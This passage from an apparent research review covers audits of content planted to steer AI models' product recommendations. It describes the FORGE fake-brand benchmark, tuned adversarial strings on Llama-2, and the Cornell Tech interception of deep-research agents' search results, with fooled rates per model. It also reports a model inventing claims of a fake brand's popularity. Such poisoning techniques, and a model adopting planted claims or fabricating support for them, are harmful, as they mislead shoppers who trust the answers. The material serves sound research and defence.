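But answers to the same question are not independent. Imagine that ChatGPT recommends Tessivac in 60% of its answers to a third of the questions, perhaps those that mention pet hair, and never in the others. The overall rate is 20%, and the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.5. With ten answers per question, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 1,600 per arm. Here is how the requirement changes with the number of repeats, if each arm has its own questions:

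| Answers per question | Questions per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 3 | 194 | 582 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 148 | 7,400 |

Increasing the number of answers per question from ten to fifty adds 5,800 answers per arm but reduces the number of questions needed by only twelve. At this correlation, no amount of repetition would reduce that number below about 145 per arm. The September audit's 351 requests per system would be equivalent to only about 175 independent answers. That is enough to show that answers vary a lot, but not to detect a ten-point effect in this design.

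The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and an auditor should estimate the real value in a pilot. Some indirect evidence suggests it could be high. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable answers were, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. This evidence is indirect because they measured the stability of answers, not how often one product appears.

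The auditor can avoid most of this problem by using the same questions in both arms. If the questions differ, one arm may happen to get more about pet hair, and Tessivac will do better in that arm whether or not the planted page works. Using the same questions gives Tessivac that advantage in both arms, so it cancels out. The remaining variation comes from random differences between repeats and any differences in how strongly the page affects the answers to each question.

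Suppose the page raises Tessivac's rate by ten points on average, and that this effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 14 points. The random variation between repeats adds a variance of about 0.0185 per question when each arm has ten answers. The number of questions needed is then

7.84 × (0.14² + 0.0185) / 0.1² ≈ 30

That comes to 300 answers per arm instead of 1,600. (With so few questions the formula is slightly optimistic, so it would be wise to add a few.)

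Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that questions they had written themselves got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, including real users' chats. An audit that uses invented questions may therefore underestimate the noise. The researchers recommend testing many questions, each before and after the change. On the live web, such a test also needs control products for which nobody has published a page.

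Detection is even easier with products that don't exist. An assistant should almost never recommend them without the planted content, so the control rate is close to zero and there is very little noise. A drawback is that assistants seem less likely to recommend unfamiliar brands.

### Brands with a head start

AI models favor some brands over others even when nobody has planted content to influence them. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested this with 80 Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. The questions went to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through their APIs, with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer. Ten repeats of each combination gave 19,200 answers. The study measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

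The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether web search was on (0.89) or off (0.87). Web search could help smaller brands by giving the model information it lacks, but the model also decides what to search for. In travel, GPT-5.5's first search named 45% of the brands from the most popular group that it later mentioned, compared with 7% of those from the least popular group.

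These figures probably understate the advantage of popular brands, because the sample includes only brands that at least one model mentioned five times or more. They also don't show that the advantage is undeserved, since popular insurers may offer better insurance.

To hold quality constant, Monaco and colleagues ran a controlled experiment similar to the CV studies. They gave four models (the same three plus DeepSeek-V3.2) a question and five product pages to rank, and changed only the names on one page. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and product names. Under invented names, it fell 0.44 places to 3.65 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). When they used the name of another real brand instead, a famous name did no measurably better than a less famous one. When the models were given the page to read, being known at all seemed to matter more than being very popular.

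Rewriting the page to appeal to AI models, without changing any facts, raised its rank by only about 0.02 places. This doesn't necessarily contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, because their best rewrite added quotations and they measured a page's share of the answer, not its rank.

The main lesson for a steering audit is to compare each product with itself. If an auditor plants a page for a famous brand and finds that assistants recommend it more than Tessivac, most of the gap may have existed before the page was planted. Experiments with invented brands may also underestimate how much the same page could help a brand the model recognises. This is a guess, however, because the ranking experiment ran only through APIs, with web search off.

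### What auditors can demand under EU law

All of these studies were done from outside the companies, but some auditors in the EU will soon be able to request more access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

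Article 37 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the provider to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors get access to all relevant data and premises, which no academic researcher has. But the provider chooses and contracts the auditor, under the audit rules on EUR-Lex. The Act limits the obvious conflicts of interest, for example by banning fees that depend on the result. OpenAI will have to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information and anything that would create a serious security weakness.

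Article 37 audits assess whether the company has complied with the Act, not how easily a seller can steer its recommendations. Steering could still fall under the company's duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to consumer protection. An audit might then check whether OpenAI has considered planted content and acted on it, without measuring how much that content changes recommendations.

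Article 40 is more useful for outside researchers. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access:

- Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already publicly accessible in the service's interface. They must disclose their funding and protect any personal data.
- "Vetted" researchers, who must also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge, can apply for non-public data. They apply through a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request.

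In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A vetted researcher might ask which pages ChatGPT's search returned for a set of shopping questions, since the website doesn't show this. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change the request if it didn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers.

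Researchers may not actually get the access they are legally entitled to. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data. Article 40 also covers data, not experiments, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to hide a planted page from half of an auditor's requests. Auditors will still have to build their own control arms.

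It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, but many answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided. If it decides that the chat function doesn't count, researchers may find it harder to get data on recommendations that ChatGPT makes purely from its training.

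## Putting a fake product into saved web pages: the FORGE benchmark

Luo and Chen's June 2026 benchmark, FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments), reduces noise by combining saved search results with invented products. A Chinese television exposé of companies that plant fake reviews for AI assistants prompted the benchmark. A simpler experiment two years before FORGE used invented coffee machines.

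### Ten invented coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the open model Llama-2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. The model almost never suggested the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then used an algorithm to tune a string, piece by piece, to make the model list that machine first, and added the string to the machine's description. The string was gibberish to humans, but with it the ColdBrew Master came first in most of 200 runs.

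In those runs the catalogue always listed the machines in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the order before each run, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank only about 40% of the time and usually made no difference otherwise. For the QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that normally came second, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Tuning the string on shuffled catalogues mostly solved this problem, but an auditor who tested only one order would have greatly overestimated the effect.

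The experiment shows that added text can change one model's answers to one question. It involved no search and no real brands, and the model always received the target product's description. The tuning also requires access to the inner workings of a model, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to outsiders. An outsider could instead tune the text on an open model, but such text mostly doesn't work on other models. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), strings tuned this way on a Llama model gained at most 0.034 on the benchmark's rank improvement scale with any language model tested, while a method called "content improvement" gained 0.279 on one of the same models. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) reports that more natural-sounding tuned text carried over well between open models but had much less effect on GPT-5.1.

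### How FORGE works

FORGE puts a fake product into saved web pages without using tuned strings or hidden commands. Luo and Chen chose 225 kinds of product and service, such as screen protectors, running shoes and bakeries in Shenzhen, across 15 categories. For each one they wrote a question in Chinese, usually asking for the five best. In April 2026 they ran a live web search for each question, discarded broken pages and video sites, and saved the first ten usable pages in their original order.

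A language model and a set of rules then proposed brands to replace on each page, and a person picked the most prominent one. A second reviewer, who independently checked 300 pages, chose the same brand 75.3% of the time. Categories with more disagreement did not have clearly higher or lower success rates for the fake brand, so these choices probably didn't distort the results much.

In the main test, the researchers replaced the chosen brands on the top three pages with a single invented one, such as "Langyu" for screen protectors. They left the rest of the text, the web addresses and the order of the pages unchanged. They then gave 12 models the same instructions, the question and all ten pages. Each model answered once per product, for a total of 2,700 answers.

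Luo and Chen's measure, the "fooled rate", is the share of answers that contain the fake brand's name. Mentions in any reasoning the model writes before its answer don't count.

### Why the brand has to be invented

If the researchers had promoted a real brand such as Xiaomi, an answer that named it might have relied on the altered pages, the other seven pages or the model's training. With an invented brand, the control rate should be about zero, so the fooled rate nearly equals the steering effect.

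Luo and Chen ran two checks for fake names appearing in answers when none had been planted. Without any pages, the models produced a fake name in 5 of 1,680 answers (0.30%). With the saved pages unaltered, none of 275 answers contained one, which puts the true rate below about 1.4%. The second check is closer to a control arm because it differs from the main test only in the brand swap. Four of the five false alarms in the first check involved a two-character name that also occurs by chance in ordinary Chinese sentences, and the fifth was a nickname for a real backpack.

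A baseline near zero also makes effects detectable with fewer answers. The formula that gave 290 answers per arm for a rise from 20% to 30% gives only about 70 for a rise from 0% to 10%.

The fake product's name has to be new to the models as well as to the auditor. For *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) searched the web for each candidate name and then tested whether language models recognised it. Luo and Chen compared their 80 names with a dictionary and a list of real brands. Seven matched something, including a car brand and a video game, though most of these could cause confusion only in unrelated product categories.

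Chu and Hou also measured how much an unfamiliar name hurts a product. They gave three models a list of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. Only one had a real brand name, and the models chose it in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons, however, they estimated that a fake brand would need a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. The models seemed to use familiarity mainly as a tiebreaker. FORGE's fake brands rarely tie with their competitors because they take over the praise on highly ranked pages, but the same pages might have helped a known brand more.

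### How often the models recommended the fake brand

On average, the models named the fake brand in 42.7% of answers when the top three pages promoted it. The rates ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3, a small open model.

| Model, tested in 2026 | Fooled rate | Fake brand listed first | Fooled rate with a caution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 5% | 44% |
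| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 11% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 16% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 17% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 21% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 22% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 32% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 25% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 45% | 72% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 74% | 53% | 73% |

(The last column belongs to a defence discussed below.)

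An answer could name the fake brand only to warn against it, so Luo and Chen checked the 1,154 answers counted as fooled. The fake brand was in the numbered list of recommendations in 99.0% of them. Only ten contained words such as "avoid" near the name, as in a product that "avoids cooking failure", and none of the eight they inspected by hand was a real warning.

Most questions asked for five products, however, so the fake brand could usually appear in any of five places. It came first in 24% of answers on average, which is the more relevant number for a shopper who buys the top pick.

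Some models also invented reasons to trust the fake brand. Claude Opus 4.7 described Langyu as frequently recommended in technical communities, although none of the three altered pages included that claim. Such claims of popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others, depending on the model.

Luo and Chen repeated the test in English with ten products in each of three categories. The average fooled rates were 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco, compared with 23%, 57% and 82% for the matching Chinese categories. The categories kept the same order, but the ranking of the models changed. Gemini 3 Flash did best in the main Chinese test, but its rate rose by 38 percentage points in English, to about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 20 points, to about 47%. These figures are rough because each model gave 30 English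 answers, but they are a good reason not to treat the table as a safety ranking of the assistants.

### One page or several

To find out how many pages it takes, Luo and Chen ran further tests on the six open models. The tests covered only the three categories where the fake brand did worst: phones and computers, home appliances, and electronics accessories.

With only the first page altered, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3 each recommended the fake brand in 27% of answers, and the other four models did so in 2% to 11%. Each rate comes from 45 answers, so 27% is 12 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 41%. When the researchers altered a single page further down, the average across the six models was 1% to 4%, though the two most susceptible models still reached 13% and 11% when the altered page was third.

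This suggests that models give the first page much more weight, but the first page may also differ from the rest in quality or relevance. Luo and Chen altered whichever page was already at each position, rather than moving one page between positions. Researchers have to reorder the same sources to separate the effect of position from that of content.

Altering more pages, starting from the top, had a much larger effect:

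| Pages altered | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ministral-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 9% | 24% | 49% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 44% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 73% | 98% |

Altering all three pages had a larger effect than the three separate effects combined. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 13% when only the first page was altered, 2% for only the second and 4% for only the third. These effects add up to about 19%, but the rate with all three pages altered was 36%. The models may have treated three pages that named the same brand as independent confirmation. The fake brand may also have done better because the swaps had removed up to three real competitors.

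### Why restaurants are easier to fake than phones

The fake brand appeared in 81.7% of answers about dining but 22.8% of those about phones and computers. Luo and Chen think this is because models have more prior knowledge of major phone brands than of, say, hotpot restaurants in Shenzhen.

To test this, they asked the six open models the same questions without any pages. They used the Jaccard index, as in the audits of search results, to measure how much the models agreed on which real brands to recommend. Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65. With only 15 categories, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.87 to −0.21, so the relationship is probably real but could be weak.

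Another explanation may be the variety of brands in the saved pages. Ten pages about a type of restaurant had 9.1 different leading brands on average, so almost every page featured a different restaurant, and a fake one on three pages stood out. Ten pages about phones and computers had only 6.8, so a fake phone had to compete with real ones that also featured on several pages. In the four models where Luo and Chen could compare the two, the number of real brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate somewhat better on average than agreement on brands did. Models might be just as easy to fool about phones if the pages they read were as varied as those about restaurants.

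### Does reasoning help?

Luo and Chen found that two open models recommended the fake brand more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, although reasoning might be expected to help them notice a fake. They ran both models on all 225 products with reasoning switched on and off. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake brand in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without it. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the rates were 80.4% and 71.6%.

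Each product was tested with and without reasoning, so only products where the two answers differ help show whether reasoning matters. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake brand only with reasoning for 53 products and only without it for 12. If reasoning made no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the same two models had lower fooled rates in the main test, 45.8% and 73.3%, apparently with reasoning on and the same settings. Luo and Chen don't explain why the rates rose in the paired test. If we compare the no-reasoning runs with the main test instead, reasoning adds about 7 points to the fooled rate for Qwen3.5-9B and 2 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

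They also found that when a model mentioned the fake brand without recommending it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended the brand. Reasoning for longer may help models catch fakes, but a longer text is also more likely to mention any given brand, so this comparison can't show whether making models reason for longer would protect shoppers.

### Four defences and their costs

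The simplest defence was a prompt that told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources support. It raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 points. The rate rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, including a rise from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by an average of about 3 points for the open models.

Luo and Chen suggest that the prompt makes models pay attention to a fake brand they would otherwise have ignored. But the way the test measures this could account for some of the rise. A cautious model might write that it left out Langyu because it couldn't verify the brand, and the program would count the model as fooled. The check for warnings covered the main test, where models weren't told to be suspicious. Someone would need to repeat that check on answers given under the caution prompt before we can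 conclude that the prompt backfires.

Two other defences filtered the recommendations afterwards:

- The first filter allowed only brands that the same model could name without reading any pages. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but also 68% of legitimate recommendations. A filter like this would shut out most new companies.
- The second allowed only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages. It caught 90% of the fakes and discarded 63% of legitimate recommendations. The threshold of four works here because the researchers had altered three pages. With a threshold of three, the filter caught 2%, and an outsider with four pages could presumably get past the stricter version.

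The fourth defence reordered the pages before the model read them, putting editorial pages first, commercial pages second and user-generated pages last. On the six open models, this lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% without discarding any recommendations. It prevented 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones.

FORGE may underestimate this defence. The researchers altered the top three pages regardless of who controlled them, so some altered pages were editorial, and the reordering could move those up. A scammer would find it much harder to alter a newspaper's review than to write a forum post.

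### What the brand swap changes

Replacing a real brand with a fake one gives the fake product the real product's praise and removes the real product from that page. The fooled rate combines the two effects. A seller who posts a review usually can't delete a competitor from someone else's page, so the swap could overstate the effect of ordinary planted content.

Luo and Chen compared the swap with two other changes to the top three pages, using five products from each category. The average fooled rate on these products was 38% for the swap, 25% when they left the real brands in place and added a short promotional paragraph, and 78% when they replaced the whole text with a fake review.

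The lower rate for the paragraph fits the idea that removing competitors matters but doesn't prove it, because the paragraph also made up a smaller part of the page, while the swap put the fake name everywhere the real one had been. The rate also wasn't lower for every model. GPT-5.4 went from 19% with the swap to 0% with the paragraph, but Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 35% to 68%.

Two more versions of each page would help separate the effect of removing the real brand from the effect of adding the fake one. In one, the auditor would remove the real brand without adding a fake one. In the other, the auditor would keep the real brand and mention the fake one as often as the swapped page does.

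The product on a swapped page may also still be recognisable. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names from product pages and asked models to guess the brand, the models were right 38% of the time. A model might therefore link the "Lange phone" to a similar real phone. In their experiment, though, changing the name did not hurt pages more when the brand was easier to guess.

### From saved pages to real shoppers

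FORGE measures uptake, which is how often an answer recommends the fake brand once the model has the altered pages. How often shoppers would see that recommendation also depends on exposure, which is how often the assistant's search returns those pages. If pages for Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) reached the top three results in 5% of searches, and the models recommended it in 42.7% of those cases, only about 2% of all answers would recommend it.

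That calculation assumes the outsider gets all three top places. By Luo and Chen's conservative count, only about a third of the pages in those places were user-generated, although 74% of the searches had at least one such page. To match the conditions of the main test, an outsider would often have to outrank shops, newspapers and brands' own sites.

Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, measured how often a search returned a passage containing an invented brand and how often the answer then mentioned the brand. The experiment used 1,000 informational articles and 60 invented brands, and added one neutral mention of a brand to an article. The search returned the passage with the brand among its top ten results for up to 82.2% of questions. The brand appeared in up to 62.7% of all answers, and in up to 75.9% of those where the search had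 found the passage. But the questions with the 82.2% retrieval rate were based on the articles, and the search covered a small collection instead of the whole web. The answer percentages also count mentions, which are weaker than recommendations.

FORGE's models answered once per product, choosing the most likely next word at each step. This "greedy" method makes results easier to reproduce, but it can't show whether a model would recommend Langyu to one shopper in ten or nine in ten. Luo and Chen checked the overall rates by letting two models vary their answers, with three runs each on 75 products. The rates changed by 3 to 8 points, so the averages are fairly stable, but the result for any single product could easily differ the next time someone asks.

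The models also could not search further. ChatGPT can search again after it reads the first results, and a search for Langyu would find no shops, prices or independent reviews. That could expose the fake, unless its promoter had planted pages for that search too.

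## Changing search results on their way to research agents: the Cornell Tech study

In FORGE, the models always received the altered pages, so the benchmark could not measure how often a search would find them. In May 2026, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech released a study that measures, in the same run, how often searches find altered content and how that content affects the answer. They tested deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations.

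### Adding text between the search engine and the agent

The researchers put a small program between the agent and the search engine. It passes each of the agent's queries to Google through a commercial service, then checks the results for a target page, such as a particular Reddit thread. If the target is there, the program adds short promotional text for an invented product to that result. Otherwise, the agent gets Google's results unchanged.

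The researchers did not change the real Reddit thread, so no shopper sees the fake product. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, they considered it unethical to publish such text on the live web.

Other tests also avoid changing the live web, but they usually set in advance what the agent will see. *SafeSearch*, a test by Dong and colleagues, inserts an unreliable website into real search results so that every agent sees the same evidence, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses a mock search engine. In the Cornell design, the agent's own queries and Google's ranking determine whether the agent sees the planted text.

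This also makes the exposed runs easy to interpret. The agent sees nothing unusual until a search first returns the target page, so the planted text can't have influenced whether the agent found the page. The Cornell study doesn't measure whether, on the live web, new text would change a page's ranking or a moderator would delete it.

### 176 questions and three related systems

The researchers began with 199 topics where forum pages seemed likely to turn up and manipulation could do harm. A language model rephrased the questions, and the researchers randomly drew 11 topics with 176 questions. The topics included antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and a choice between a Roomba and a Dyson vacuum. Nearly a third of the questions (55) were about cancelling a service from Amazon or Comcast or finding its phone number. These weren't requests for a product,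 but a fake cancellation service could still profit from them.

They tested three open-source systems, all with GPT-4o-mini writing the text:

- STORM, from *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024), simulates conversations between a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers from online sources.
- Co-STORM, by Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, lets a user watch and occasionally steer a discussion among several agents.
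- OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and searches for each. Its developers built it partly on STORM, according to *OmniThink* (2025).

Because the three are relatives, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent designs would be.

### Pages that return for many phrasings

Text planted on one page can affect a whole topic only if systems keep retrieving that page when people word their questions differently. The researchers called a page recurring if a system retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. They counted only pages on sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, which supplied 17% to 23% of everything the systems retrieved.

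STORM had 163 recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM's total is higher partly because it reads 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. One video comparing vacuums came up in OmniThink's searches for all 11 phrasings of the Roomba question.

Recurrence varied widely across topics, however. The Amazon and Comcast topics accounted for 84 of STORM's 163 recurring pages, but they also had more questions than most topics, which gives a page more chances to come up twice. Antivirus software had six recurring pages, and the two topics on supplements had three between them.

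The questions within a topic were also close paraphrases of each other. Real shoppers probably vary their wording more and mention details such as budgets, pets and carpets, so the same page would come up less often.

### Exposure times uptake

A report can mention the fake product either after the agent was exposed to the planted text or without any exposure. The overall probability is therefore

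Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention | no exposure)

No report mentioned a fake product without exposure, so the second term is zero, leaving

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

For Co-STORM, with one altered page per topic, this gives 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The second factor is the uptake rate, but the researchers counted any appearance of the product's name, a looser standard than counting only recommendations.

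| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Page cited, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Product mentioned, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Product mentioned, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the results, that range is the share of *exposed* runs that mention the product. Of all runs, 22–37% mention it.

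The exposure rates come from a case that favours the outsider, because the researchers picked each target from pages that had already come up often in the same system's searches. A typical forum page would have much lower exposure.

The researchers called exposure the bottleneck for Co-STORM. That is true for citations, since the system cited the altered page whenever it retrieved it, but uptake limited mentions more than exposure did. The mention rate would have risen to 50.6% if every run had been exposed, and to 60.6% if every exposed run had mentioned the product.

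The exposure and uptake rates have to come from the same pool of runs. Suppose a page about Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) has 90% exposure and 20% uptake for questions about pet hair, and 10% exposure and 80% uptake for questions about small flats. The true mention rates are 18% and 8%, which average 13%. Multiplying the average exposure by the average uptake would give 50% × 50% = 25%, almost twice the true average.

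### How each system selects text

Because the three systems used the same language model and search service, much of the difference between them probably comes from how they search and how they choose what the model reads.

Co-STORM joins the text from all retrieved pages and cuts it off at 1,000 words per turn of the discussion. Text unused in one turn can return in a later one. STORM allows 4,000 words and runs three conversations of three turns each, so the planted text has several chances to be used, but a simulated expert may also ignore it. OmniThink divides the material into chunks and keeps only the three most similar to the topic of each section of the report, which often excludes the planted text.

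The researchers ranked Co-STORM as the most susceptible system. But people asking these questions would have seen the fake product more often in STORM. Its uptake was slightly lower, but it searched more widely and so had higher exposure.

OmniThink's lower uptake could be partly chance. Even if all 176 questions counted, Co-STORM would have had about 107 exposed runs and OmniThink about 101. With those counts, the 12.8-percentage-point difference in uptake has a margin of error of about 13.4 points, and the real margin is wider because questions on the same topic are similar. But the difference is probably real, because OmniThink also had the lowest uptake when the researchers altered three pages per topic, a whole forum section or full threads. Showing that text selection causes the difference would require running OmniThink without that step.

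Measuring exposure and uptake separately was especially useful when the researchers altered results from an entire forum section instead of one page. OmniThink's exposure rate rose from 57.4% to 86.4%, but its uptake rate fell from 37.8% to 23.1%, so the overall mention rate barely changed, from 21.7% to 20.0%. An audit that recorded only the final reports would have missed both changes.

### Short excerpts and whole threads

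In the main test, the agents saw only Google's excerpt of each page, typically about 25 words, and the program added about 13 words to it. A real comment might not appear in that excerpt, because Google selects which part of a long thread to show. The study therefore measures exposure to the page, which is likely to be higher than exposure to the planted comment.

A second test avoids this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with a longer promotional text at the end. The researchers compared its uptake rates with those for one altered excerpt, but the whole-thread test used three target pages per topic, so the three-page excerpt test is a better comparison:

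| Three altered pages per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake, excerpts | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Uptake, whole threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Mentioned in all runs, excerpts | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mentioned in all runs, whole threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

Uptake fell by 9 to 12 points, which is modest given that the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The overall rates fell further because exposure also fell, most of all for Co-STORM (from 66.1% to 35.7%). The researchers don't explain why exposure fell. One possibility is that the whole-thread version worked only for Reddit, so target pages on other sites dropped out.

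Uptake also varied by topic. When exposed, STORM mentioned a fake roadside assistance company in every report but never mentioned a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown currencies. In the vacuum comparison, STORM's uptake was 18% and Co-STORM's 14%, perhaps because a third product is less relevant to a question about two named ones. Most topics had only 11 questions, so these rates are very rough.

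### A fake compound in 460 supplement questions

The two supplement topics in the main test had almost no exposure, but the researchers later returned to supplements because Reddit moderators were already reporting promotional spam. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, blaming a coordinated effort to influence AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

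For this test, the researchers collected posts from Reddit supplement communities and had a language model turn them into 460 questions. They kept only compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. They then ran the questions through Co-STORM and had their program promote a compound that doesn't exist.

The agent was exposed in 99 runs (21.5%) and mentioned the fake compound in 46 (10.0%). Uptake in exposed runs was therefore 46.5%, close to Co-STORM's 50.6% in the main test, but the exposure rate was only about a third of Co-STORM's. The lower overall rate seems to come almost entirely from the search step. The supplement questions varied more than the main test's paraphrases, which fits the idea that paraphrases inflate recurrence.

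Not all 46 mentions were clear recommendations. One report included a claim that some users had switched to the fake compound for better results, which is closer to hearsay than to advice. The question behind that report began "What was my first experience with" and went on to name a compound. It makes little sense to ask an assistant this, which suggests that the automatic rewriting sometimes went wrong.

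### What it costs to exclude forums

The simplest defence is to remove user-generated sites from the search results. When the researchers did this, Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages. It read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9.

The average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Both drops are small, but a language model gave the quality scores, and the researchers warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the report is written. A report could lose the only warning from owners that a vacuum breaks after a year and still get the same score. We would need to compare the recommendations themselves, perhaps against independent product tests, to know what shoppers lose.

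Filters for unnatural wording didn't solve the problem either. The planted text was more fluent than genuine comments, so these filters would have removed the genuine comments instead.

The researchers also tried to detect manipulation by comparing each affected report with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on *different* questions within a topic, so the researchers concluded that this kind of check doesn't work. But reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question, the duplicate control that Hannák and colleagues used for search results.

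### How far the results apply to commercial agents

High uptake is not limited to older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which was already old in 2026. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on a private collection of 72,039 real web pages with fake ones mixed in. A fake brand counted as endorsed only if the final answer presented it positively. In runs where the models were exposed to the fake pages, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand 30% to 52% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol 33% to 48%, depending on how the pages presented their claims. These rates can't be compared directly with the Cornell results because the fake pages differed too much from the Cornell texts.

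Bi and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the agents about planted content. It reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rates to between 17% and 33% but hardly changed GPT-5.6-sol's. In FORGE, a caution prompt had seemed to make closed models worse. The newer result makes it more plausible that this was partly because FORGE counted warnings as mentions.

The Cornell researchers couldn't intercept searches inside OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents, because those searches run on the companies' own servers. Despite its headline, Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* notes that the full test covered only the three open systems. The researchers could only count citations in the commercial agents' reports on the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748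 (0.4%).

OpenAI's 0.4% may mean that its agent rarely reads forums, or that it reads them and doesn't cite them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found the second pattern in a different OpenAI product, a small GPT-5.4 model with web search. The model often retrieved Reddit threads, but their odds of being cited were about 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank. Counting citations may therefore understate how much forum text OpenAI's agent reads.

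The exposure rates are even harder to apply to commercial agents than the uptake rates, because all three open systems used Google's results. In tests on questions about home internet, Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's search retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries. A forum thread that STORM retrieves repeatedly might therefore never reach ChatGPT, or vice versa. To measure exposure in a commercial agent, auditors would have to either publish test pages on the live web or have the provider run the interception on its own servers.

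## Publishing test pages on the live web

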